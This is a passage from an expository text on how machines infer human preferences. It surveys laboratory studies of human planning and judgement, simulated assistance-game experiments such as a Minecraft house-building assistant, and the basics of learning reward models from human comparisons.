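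The 63% theorem resembles the guarantee Russell wants, because it compares an assistant with what efficient algorithms can achieve. But it covers only repeated single exchanges, and its definition of "efficient" includes any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, whereas bounded optimality depends on the actual machine and its deadlines.

In Russell and Subramanian's account of bounded optimality, the utility function scores complete histories of the world. The designer uses it to choose a program, but the program doesn't need to contain it. A program could therefore serve Maya's ranking of futures well without storing it or comparing any two complete futures. Someone would still have to prove that the program serves her ranking well, and Russell wrote in 2019 that such a theorem for really intelligent machines in the real world was a long way off.

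## Laboratory experiments on how people plan and compare

A machine that infers preferences from behaviour needs a model of how people decide. Psychologists and economists study this with tasks small enough that they can work out the best answer and see where people depart from it.

### How far ahead people look

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues gave 46 volunteers in London a planning task with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed number of points, which partly determined the volunteers' pay. They had to plan between two and eight moves, and eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, they entered the whole sequence before seeing any of it carried out.

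The biggest win, 140 points, sometimes came right after the biggest loss, which was 70, 100 or 140 points depending on the group. Huys and colleagues suspected that people stop thinking about a sequence as soon as they reach a large loss. This shortcut didn't lower scores in the 140 group, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. It did lower scores in the other groups, most of all in the 70 group, where losing 70 and then winning 140 leaves a player 70 points ahead. Volunteers used the shortcut about equally in all three groups. In the fitted model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other moves.

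When people had only three moves to plan, they accepted a moderate loss to reach the win that followed, but they tended to avoid the same three moves when these came at the end of a five-move problem.

Dislike of losses could explain some of this. Suppose a sequence loses 100 points and then wins 140. Someone who stops at the loss values it at −100. Someone who considers the whole sequence would have to count the loss as −240 to reach the same value. Huys and colleagues estimated that their volunteers weighed losses only about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, and including the shortcut still improved the model's predictions after they allowed for this. A machine built on the assumption that these people had considered every sequence would therefore greatly overestimate their dislike of losses.

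Board games give people more room to plan. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of noughts and crosses played on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and explores the most promising continuations first. It also leaves out some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. In one experiment with 40 players, the model predicted 41% of their moves exactly.

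Thirty people then played over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer oversights for 46. Planning depth also increased with practice among 1,000 people who played for fun on a mobile app.

By the model's estimate, people plan four to six moves ahead, which is further than earlier studies found or players' own accounts suggest. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against reading this as four to six equally definite moves. The model adds noise at each step, so it plans the later moves only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds a move, players planned further ahead but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

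People who have never played a game before seem to plan much less. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented variations on this kind of game and had 302 people play each other, once per game. A model that looks one move ahead and checks whether the move helps the player or blocks the opponent explained most moves better than a model that searches about five moves deep. It was the best of three models in 37 of 41 games, and it examined about 500 times fewer positions than the deeper one. The deeper model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so depth wasn't the only difference between them. Towards the end of a game, models with deeper search did about as well.

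Collins and colleagues also asked 238 people to judge how 121 games would turn out before playing them. The answers looked as if each person had imagined about six quick games between players who don't look far ahead, and counted the results. On the 78 games whose outcome under perfect play is known, these judgements were reasonable but far from exact. This is perhaps the nearest laboratory equivalent of Alice comparing the library with the mine, since she has never done either job and will make such a choice only a few times. If she imagines a handful of crude versions of each life, her preference will depend partly on which versions come to mind. However, the games were all close relatives of noughts and crosses, and Collins and colleagues leave open how people approach less familiar kinds of problem.

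Planning depth also depends on what the task requires. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) used gem-collecting puzzles that required looking one to eight steps ahead, and compared people's first attempts with those of artificial planners of different depths. At each level of difficulty, people most closely matched the planner that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle. So a machine can't rely on one measurement of a person's planning depth for every decision.

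### Leaving things out

People can also make planning easier by simplifying the problem before they start. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, studied this with mazes. In their theory, a planner chooses which obstacles to include in a mental map by maximising

value of the map = how well the resulting plan works − the cost of keeping the map in mind

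where the cost grows with the number of obstacles on the map. Suppose each wasted step costs 1 point and each obstacle in mind costs 2. A wall across the direct route is worth including if forgetting it would waste eight steps. A wall in a far corner, which no sensible route goes near, isn't worth including.

After people planned a route, the experimenters asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. In other versions, the experimenters tested whether people remembered where each obstacle was. People tended to notice and remember the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their mental map. They could be largely unaware of other obstacles in plain view.

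Under the theory, finding the best map requires working out how well a plan made from each simplified map would do in the full maze. That takes more work than planning in the full maze once, so people must find good simplifications some other way. The experiments support the theory's predictions about which details people keep, but don't show how people choose them.

Splitting a task into stages also saves effort. With two options at each of twenty steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences to consider. If the planner picks a halfway point and plans each half separately, the number falls to 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048. But the best route may not go through that point.

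Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested whether people choose subgoals, or intermediate places to aim for, that save planning effort. Each of the 806 participants learned to find their way around one of thirty networks of eight places, then answered questions about which places they used as subgoals. This idea fitted their answers better than two rival theories did. The best predictor was a simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places, as bridges and main junctions do in a city. Such places are good subgoals under the theory because they tend to reduce planning effort, but someone could learn to use them from experience without calculating anything.

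### Russell's subroutines

Russell thinks people organise whole lives in a similar way, and he compares their nested goals to the subroutines of a computer program. While typing a sentence, he can choose how to continue it, but it doesn't occur to him to stop and take an online rap course or burn down his house for the insurance. He admits that some of the options he ignores may be better than what he is doing.

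The maze and network experiments support part of this picture, since they show that people plan in stages and leave things out. But the experimenters gave participants a goal, and what participants left out was mostly irrelevant to it. Russell claims that people also overlook options that would serve them better. The six-box task is closer to what he describes, because its volunteers stopped looking and so missed larger winnings. None of these experiments gave people anything like the range of alternatives that a writer has at a desk.

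Overlooked options can mislead machines that infer preferences. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats an hour of typing as thousands of refusals of every other available activity, and each refusal as evidence that the alternative was worse. If the person never thought of the rap course, those refusals are not evidence about it. Russell concludes that a machine needs to work out which subroutine a person is in and how it relates to the person's longer-term goals. He adds that the answer may differ a good deal between people.

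### Do people fail where computers struggle?

Bossaerts and colleagues complained that critics of Savage had rarely measured how much mental effort his axioms require or how much people can supply. Two of them, Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts, had already begun to study this with the knapsack problem. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (2016), they had about twenty volunteers pack as much value as possible into a virtual knapsack with a weight limit, choosing from ten or twelve items with different weights and values.

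They rated each problem's difficulty by how many items must be packed in advance for a simple computer method to find the best solution. The method repeatedly adds whichever item has the most value per kilogram and still fits. Suppose a rucksack holds 10 kilograms, and the choice is between a stove (6 kilograms, worth 9), a tent (5 kilograms, worth 7) and a sleeping bag (5 kilograms, worth 6). The method packs the stove first, and then nothing else fits, so the load is worth 9. If somebody puts the tent in first, the stove no longer fits, so the method adds the sleeping bag, and the load is worth 13, which is the best possible. This problem therefore has a difficulty of one.

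People did worse on the problems that are harder by this measure. Only a minority found the best load, and those who did often seemed not to know it, because adding up a load shows what it is worth but not whether another load is worth more.

The same group later used a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any particular method of solving the problem. *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) tested people on yes-or-no versions of the knapsack problem, the travelling salesman problem and 3SAT, a satisfiability problem. In the knapsack task, for example, people had to decide whether any load within the weight limit was worth at least a target amount. This is easy when the target is low, because almost any full rucksack reaches it, or very high, because plainly none does. Cases in between are harder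 for computers, and in all three tasks people also took longer and made more mistakes on them.

These experiments suggest that people and computers find many of the same cases difficult when problem size stays roughly the same. They don't test the theorems about intractability directly, because a rucksack problem with ten items has only 1,024 possible loads. An assistant could use the findings to interpret a person's poor choices. If a problem is hard by computational measures, its difficulty is a good explanation for a poor choice, whereas the same choice in an easy problem may reveal something about what the person wants. Lee Sedol's losing moves are an obvious candidate for this analysis, but nobody has a reliable measure of how hard a Go position is for a human.

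### Two decisions that add up

Camara's theorem predicts that people who choose rationally and tractably will often consider decisions one at a time. The best-known evidence that people do so comes from a question that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. People had to make two choices together:

- A: gain $240 for certain, or B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000.
- C: lose $750 for certain, or D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

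Most people (73%) chose A and D. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

When later researchers repeated the question with real money, only about 30% chose A and D. Ellis and Freeman point out that the other answers don't show how people were deciding, because someone could reach them by considering the choices either separately or together. They therefore designed experiments in which the two approaches lead to different answers.

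In one of these, 101 students bought imaginary apples and oranges, and a formula turned the fruit into dollars:

pay = ⅖ × (√apples + √oranges)²

A balanced basket of apples and oranges pays the most. In one decision, the student bought fruit at two shops. The first charged 2 tokens for an apple and 1 for an orange, and the student had 8 tokens to spend there. The second charged 2 tokens for either fruit, and the student had 24 tokens to spend there.

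Someone who treats each shop separately buys 1 apple and 6 oranges in the first and 6 of each in the second. That makes 7 apples and 12 oranges, worth about $14.93. Someone who considers both shops together buys only oranges in the first, where they are cheap, and mostly apples in the second, and ends up with 10 of each, worth $16.

Ellis and Freeman ran similar experiments with 99 students who divided money between risky assets and 102 who divided it between two strangers. They classified each student by the model that best fitted all of that student's choices, after adjusting for the fact that some models fit almost anything. Narrow bracketing, which means treating each part of a decision separately, best described 67% of the shoppers, 75% of those dividing money between strangers and 78% of the investors. Considering the parts together best described 27%, 10% and 2% of these groups, respectively.

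The number of combinations can't explain this, since a student who spends every token has only 65 possible pairs of baskets, from 5 in the first shop and 13 in the second. Failure to look at both parts doesn't fully explain it either. In an online version of the investment task, 28 of the 102 people whose screens separated the two parts looked at both before making their final choices in each two-part decision. Ellis and Freeman still classified 21 of those 28 as narrow bracketers. An instruction to examine both parts made people more likely to look but had no clear effect on how they chose. Perhaps people carry over a habit that saves effort in larger problems, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

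An observer will misread people's preferences if it misjudges which choices they consider together. In one part of the experiment with strangers, students divided $16 between two people. Those who considered both parts together gave one stranger $14 and the other $2, which looks like indifference to fairness. But in the other part they gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each received $14 in total. A machine that saw only one part would have rated these students as caring least about equality, even though they split the total equally.

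### Judging long episodes

In Russell's two-films test, a viewer compares whole lives. Experiments on much shorter episodes suggest that the viewer's judgment might leave out much of what happened. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One immersion lasted 60 seconds at 14 degrees Celsius. The other began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. When the students had to repeat one of the two, about two thirds chose the longer one.

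Anyone trying to minimise total discomfort should choose the shorter immersion, because the longer one includes all the same discomfort and then adds more. Kahneman's explanation is that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its last. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 in water at 14 degrees and falls to 5 by the end of the longer immersion. The average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the short immersion and 6.5 for the long one, so people remember the long one as better. Adding up the pain second by second gives 480 for the short immersion and more than 600 for the long one.

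Later work has largely supported this. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies. The average of the peak and the end correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall judgements of an experience, while duration had almost no effect. The average of all the moments predicted these judgements about as well, so the evidence is stronger for neglect of duration than for the exact peak-and-end formula.

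The effect also appears outside the laboratory. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors lengthened the procedure for half of them by briefly leaving the instrument still at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as somewhat less unpleasant than the other patients did.

In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to judge descriptions of the whole life of an imaginary woman who died suddenly and painlessly. Doubling the length of a very happy life made little difference to the ratings. Adding five years that were pleasant, but less so than the rest, lowered them. The descriptions were a few lines of text, far less detailed than Russell's films, but this is the kind of comparison he has in mind.

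Russell accepts the cold-water result but denies that it proves the students irrational, since people needn't value an episode by the sum of its moments. Memories also matter to people for years, so someone who judges an experience by memory may be considering how it will affect the rest of their life. This is a fair defence of someone who prefers a life with a good ending. It is less convincing for the cold-water experiment, where 30 more seconds of pain bring only a slightly better memory of the episode.

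Kahneman later wrote that the students would certainly have chosen the shorter immersion if he had asked whether they wanted all 90 seconds or only the first part. If he is right, the same people would rank the same two episodes in opposite orders, depending on whether they judged them from memory or from a description. That would be a problem for the two-films test, which relies on the viewer's memory but is supposed to reveal a preference the viewer already had.

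How much people neglect duration depends on the question. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, argued that people who rate a single episode often assume they are being asked how intense it was, or compare it with other episodes of similar length. When the researchers asked in ways that discouraged this, people paid more attention to duration. Alice's verdict on her two films might therefore change if somebody reminded her that one life lasted twenty years longer. Russell's description doesn't specify whether the person running the test should remind her.

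### When the experimenter sets the payoffs

In the six-box task, the knapsack problems and the shopping experiment, the researchers decided which outcomes were better by paying more for them, so they could identify some choices as mistakes rather than preferences. For example, when volunteers in the six-box task had one move left, they sometimes had to choose between gaining 20 points and losing 20. About 40% of the time they mistakenly took the loss, apparently because it led to a box from which they had often gone on to win 140.

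The payments in these tasks supplied the ranking of outcomes, so success wouldn't show that people have a ranking of their own futures. Failures can't show that people lack an underlying ordering either, since participants presumably preferred more money to less throughout. The experiments reveal the methods participants used to pursue that money.

Ellis and Freeman's experiment with strangers comes closer to testing people's own preferences, because the students' pay didn't depend on how they divided the money. In a decision with only one part, they divided $28 between two strangers in steps of $2, and 84% gave each stranger $14. The two-part decision described above also allowed $14 each, but a student who split the tokens evenly in each part gave one stranger $13 and the other $14, which is worse for one of them and better for neither. Most students seem to have clearly preferred $14 each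 when they could see it as a single option, and many missed it when they had to assemble it from two parts. However, the one-part decision had only fifteen options, so it is weak evidence about whether the same students could rank complete lives.

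## Experiments with assistants in simulated worlds

In the experiments on planning, researchers chose the payoffs and watched people pursue them. To test an assistant, researchers add it as a second player that can't see the payoffs. Most of these tests take place in simulated worlds, where mistakes harm nobody and a program can stand in for the person thousands of times.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe previous work on assistance games as limited to about ten or fewer possible reward functions, small two-dimensional grids, and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

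### Sandwiches and soup

Malik and colleagues timed their new planning method against standard exact planning in a cooking game. A person wants one of several recipes, and at each turn she and a robot can each add one ingredient or do nothing. They score 1 point if they complete the recipe she wants and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in a third of a second.

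The best strategies included some odd behaviour. A sandwich needs meat and bread, and soup needs meat, bread and tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A person who wants soup then adds tomatoes, but a person who wants a sandwich wastes a turn by doing nothing, because bread could belong to either meal. The robot can infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup.

This works well only if people choose ingredients to teach the robot which meal they want. In a version with four recipes, simulated people who did this got the right meal more than 90% of the time. When they chose ingredients as if they were cooking alone, the figure fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if they also made random mistakes.

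### A house that only one player can see

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with far more possible goals, so they used a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. An assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan. At each step, both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though only a small share are valid at any moment. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person builds.

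The score depends on the smallest number of blocks the players would still have to place or break to finish the house. Both players gain 1 point when an action lowers this number by one and lose 1 point when an action raises it by one.

The houses come from an earlier project in which volunteers built whatever they liked, and the largest measure 9 × 8 × 8. If any block could go anywhere, that space would allow 10⁵⁷⁶ layouts. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, the same as the number of candidates in the earlier calculation that gave a minimum of 1,329 yes-or-no answers. But the assistant doesn't need to identify the whole house, because placing a block helps on average if the block is more likely to be right than wrong.

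### A forecast for every block

AssistanceZero uses a neural network that gives a probability for each of the ten block types at each of the 1,100 positions. This takes only 11,000 numbers, whereas storing a probability for every possible house would take 10⁴⁰⁰. The same network predicts the person's next action, suggests moves for the assistant and estimates how many more points will be scored.

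A separate forecast for each position is enough to score a move because the points add up block by block. Suppose the network predicts an 80% chance that an empty position needs planks and a 20% chance that it stays empty. Placing planks there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, whatever the rest of the house looks like.

The blocks in a real house are correlated. If the left wall has a window, the right wall probably has one too, and a list of separate probabilities can't represent that connection. The network compensates by making a new forecast after every action, using its memory of the game so far, so when the person puts a window in one wall, the forecast for the opposite wall can change. In a test without this memory, the assistant contributed nothing to the house.

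The network learns these forecasts from simulated games. The assistant can't see the house while it plays, but the training program has access to it and adjusts the network to give the true blocks a higher probability.

### Tree search on a small case

AssistanceZero plans by using these forecasts in *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates a limited number of possible continuations and explores promising moves more often.

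Suppose two jobs remain on Maya's house. The assistant will move, then Maya, then the assistant again. One job is to dig out a foundation block that certainly has to go. The other is to place the door, which has a 60% chance of belonging on the left and a 40% chance of belonging on the right. Maya will use her move to lay a path to the door's intended position, revealing the correct side. Her own points are the same whatever the assistant does, so we can leave them out.

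The assistant can start with the door, on the left, or with the digging. Each simulation follows one imagined continuation until it reaches a position that the search hasn't seen before:

1. The network suggests the door with probability 0.6 and digging with 0.4, so the first simulation tries the door. On average this earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. The program picks an action for Maya at random, using the forecast of her behaviour, and arrives at a new position. The network estimates that 1 more point is available from there, so the total is 1.2.
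2. The second simulation tries digging, which earns 1 point. Maya's imagined path goes to the left. The network estimates that 0.5 points remain, which is too low, and the total is 1.5.
3. Digging now has the better average, so the third simulation digs again, and Maya's path again goes to the left. The search has seen this position before, so it continues. It places the door on the left for another point, and the game ends with a total of 2. The average for digging rises to 1.75.

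At each position, the search picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Q is the action's average total so far, and P is the probability that the network suggested for it. N counts the earlier choices at this position, and n counts how many of them were this action. The constant c, which is 1 here, controls how much the search explores. Before the third simulation, digging scores 1.5 + 0.4 × √2 ÷ 2, or about 1.78, and the door scores about 1.62. The second term shrinks each time the search tries an action, so an action that it has neglected eventually gets another chance. (The real program also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1.)

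After the simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most. If 16 of 20 simulations started with digging and 4 with the door, it digs with probability 16^1.5 ÷ (16^1.5 + 4^1.5), or 89%. Digging first is the right choice, since it leads to 2 points and starting with the door leads to only 1.2 on average. Digging first scores higher because Maya reveals where the door goes before the assistant has to place it, and the assistant learns to favour it without a programmed rule about gathering information.

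In the full game, a single action by each player allows up to 400 million combinations. AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations per move during training and 20 in tests, about as many as a graphics card could run in real time. Beyond the simulated moves, it relied on its network's estimate of future points. With a discount factor of 0.95, a point earned 100 steps later counts for only 0.6% of a point earned now.

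During training, the network learns to suggest the moves that the search selects. Laidlaw and colleagues then tried the trained assistant without any search, and it did just as well, so the search was useful mainly for training the network.

### Results with simulated builders

The first comparison was with PPO, a widely used learning method that adjusts an assistant's behaviour according to the points it earns. PPO doesn't separately predict the goal or use search. The tests used 1,000 games with houses that didn't appear in training, and a program trained to imitate people played the builder.

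| Assistant | House completed | Builder's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best of many variants | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because the points are a noisy signal. The points depend partly on what the builder does, and even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant places are mistakes, so PPO learns to build almost nothing.

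They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learn by imitation, as chatbots do in the first stages of training. One predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident enough, as autocomplete does. The other had further training on games in which an experienced player helped someone build. A more realistic simulated builder needed 245 actions to build alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

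AssistanceZero practised helping for about eight million simulated steps, while the second imitator learned to help from nine games with a single human helper. Some of the difference between them may come from the amount of practice rather than from treating assistance as a game with a hidden goal.

### Choosing a simulated person

AssistanceZero needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for this role with recordings of 18 games by five people. People working alone finished 25% of a house in three minutes, while a model that planned almost optimally with some random noise, roughly as Boltzmann rationality assumes, finished 79%. A model that only imitated the recorded players finished 9%, because its small errors accumulated.

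The best compromise was a method called piKL, which runs a tree search but keeps it close to what the imitation model would do. It finished 26% in three minutes and 75% in ten, compared with 80% for people. Assistants worked best with the other simulated people after practising with piKL models, and worst after practising with the near-optimal planners.

### Sixteen builders

Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the second imitator, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They didn't know which helper they had. On a five-point scale, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

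The assistant's response to corrections impressed participants. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the remaining extra blocks. Nobody had programmed this behavior either. A broken block is evidence of how high the person wants the wall, so the assistant's forecast changes for the whole row.

### From building to conversation

Gensyn's company announcement *Introducing BlockAssist* presents an open-source Minecraft assistant with the same set-up. Replacing blocks with language would be a bigger step, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed as future work.

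In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) did a version of this using existing language models without further training. Their assistant, REVOIR, decides whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask a question first. A language model generates a few descriptions of what the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's likely answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act with those answers.

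Suppose Maya asks for porridge, and REVOIR estimates a 70% probability that she wants dairy milk. If it uses dairy milk without asking, the expected score is 0.7. If a question takes 0.1 points off the score for her effort, asking first gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so REVOIR should ask. But if she can send the porridge back, also for a 0.1-point deduction, using dairy milk without asking has an expected score of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so it should not ask. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct it afterwards, while the other methods asked more.

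In a simulated kitchen with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk", REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it was given examples of other users. A model trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Another language model played the user in all these tests. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question whose answer is useful only when combined with the answer to another.

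### People who give in or get stuck

All these assistants depend on a model of how people act. Boltzmann rationality treats poor choices as random errors, but *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes false beliefs and temptation in the model.

They modeled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away might count for 1/(1 + *d*) of its value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her now. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

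In one example from Evans and colleagues, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Over three trips, another simulated walker eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once. Under a model that doesn't account for temptation, the inferred preference is for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59 to the walker really preferring the café. When 120 people judged similar walks, they also rated temptation as the best explanation.

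A probability of 0.59 is far from conclusive, and it rises if the program assumes that random slips are rarer. The model also assumes that what people want from a distance is what they really want. Someone who likes doughnuts could disagree, and the walks don't provide evidence to decide who is right. This is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable.

Other mistakes come from planning too little. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who search for a plan until they reach a random limit, follow the best partial plan they have found, and then search again. In one example, a player in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. She uses her first key to get closer to it, without noticing that she needs to collect two other keys, and gets stuck. The paper's program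 correctly infers that she wanted the gem, whereas an observer who assumes that people always choose achievable goals would have to conclude that she wanted something else.

The program keeps a set of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. When the player does something that a hypothesis didn't predict, that hypothesis loses weight. The program extends a plan only when the player finishes or leaves it, so it never has to work out a complete plan for every possible goal. In a range of puzzles, it was more accurate than a standard Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning, often with a tiny fraction of the computation. A model like this could also explain Lee Sedol's losing moves.

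Some people plan further ahead than others. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2024) therefore estimated each person's planning budget together with their goal. In navigation, communication and chess, its models predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the estimated budgets were related to the players' skill.

### Keeping several guesses

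In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to guess a person's goal while the person is still acting. They didn't give the model the right answers. They rewarded it for guesses that would make the person's actions likely and that would sound plausible even before seeing those actions. They also rewarded it for spreading its probability over several guesses.

In a simulated home, a helper watched someone do a job such as setting the table and fetched things the person might need. The helper made the work 19.1% faster. With only one guess at a time, the gain fell to 10.3% because the helper committed too early. Without the reward for spreading probability, the gain fell to 5.2%. Twelve people worked 19.7% faster with the helper than alone, compared with 2.6% faster when the helper used the same language model before training.

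Changing guesses too often is also a problem. In a simpler grid world, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, provided no speed-up. Its guesses changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

The plausibility reward stops the model from making guesses that would explain any fetching, such as that the person wants every object in the kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations similarly fit any behaviour. Without this reward, the helper's gain was 17.0%.

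### What the approximations save and assume

These systems all avoid computing a full ranking of futures, but each approximation depends on an assumption about the person or the world.

| Approximation | What it saves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed family of rewards, such as Malik and colleagues' recipes | The assistant only has to learn which member of the family applies | What the person wants is in the family |
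| Goals split into parts, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' block forecasts | 11,000 probabilities replace one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses | The score adds up over the parts |
| A limited horizon, such as the single question that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant looks ahead | The planner doesn't have to follow every later consequence | Later consequences are small, or a single estimate captures them |
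| Sampled instead of complete search | 20 to 100 simulations replace up to 400 million combinations of two actions | The samples include the continuations that matter |
| A learned model of the human | The assistant faces a one-player planning problem and can practise without real people | New users behave like the people in the data, even when they have an assistant |

The assumption about sampling is the easiest to check, because an engineer can run more simulations and see whether the assistant's choices change.

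### Houses and lives

The Minecraft game has far more possible futures than goals. With 20,000 possible actions at each of 1,500 steps, one player alone has up to 10⁶⁴⁵⁰ sequences of actions. Choosing any one house as the goal is enough to rank all these futures. Placing a wrong block loses a point and breaking it regains the point, so apart from discounting, the total score depends only on how close the final world is to the goal house. The assistant acts on this ranking without listing the futures. This supports Russell's view that a huge number of futures doesn't by itself make preferences over them unusable.

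These tasks only weakly resemble a life, though. Each goal is one finished state, and two ways of reaching it differ only in how soon the points arrive. People also care about much of what happens along the way. Alice would care what forty years in a mine were like, not just how her belongings were arranged at the end.

Mistakes in the game are also easy to undo, so the assistant can guess with little risk. If it places a wrong block, breaking the block fixes the mistake. But an assistant that persuaded Alice to turn down the library job might not be able to get it back for her.

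The builders in the experiment didn't have to work out what they wanted either. The experimenters gave them a goal, a house they could display on the screen as transparent blocks, just as experimenters supplied the payoffs in the laboratory tasks. The training program also had the true houses and used them to correct the network's forecasts. Nobody has a collection of people's true rankings of whole lives to train on. The method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need true goals, but it relies on a model of how people act on their goals, and such a model is much harder to test for choices that shape a whole life.

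The most restrictive feature is the block-by-block score. Suppose Maya wants exactly one door, on the left or the right, and doesn't mind which. None of the game's 10⁴⁰⁰ goals can represent this, even though there are only four possible outcomes for the doors. For the same reason, no fixed scores for her meals could represent her wish to cook exactly one of lunch and dinner.

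## What deployed language models learn from human judgements

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and they can't be scored piece by piece as a Minecraft house can be scored block by block. Companies still train their models to favour some answers over others, using judgements of a tiny fraction of them. This is the largest practical attempt so far to extend a few comparisons to a vast space.

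### Clips of one or two seconds

The method became well known through work on simulated robots and Atari video games. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to assign a reward to every step so that the clip people preferred would tend to have the higher total. The robot learned to maximise this predicted reward, and people then compared clips of its new behaviour.

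A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone writing a reward function for backflips. On eight standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons by people or by a program standing in for them worked nearly as well as the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the learning agent learned most of them to some extent but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

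Christiano and colleagues describe their set-up as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. They assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They also assumed that the value of a clip is the undiscounted sum of its step rewards. This second assumption allows judgements of clips lasting a second or two to cover runs of any length. It works for a backflip, but someone who saw Maya's month one evening at a time could not tell whether she had enough variety.

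People also had to keep comparing new clips throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips made early in training, it captured only part of what people wanted. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

### Fitting a reward model

A chatbot's *reward model* is usually a language model adapted to produce a single number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this number usually comes from the end of the answer, so it scores the whole text at once. Raters read a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model learns to predict their choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

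P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

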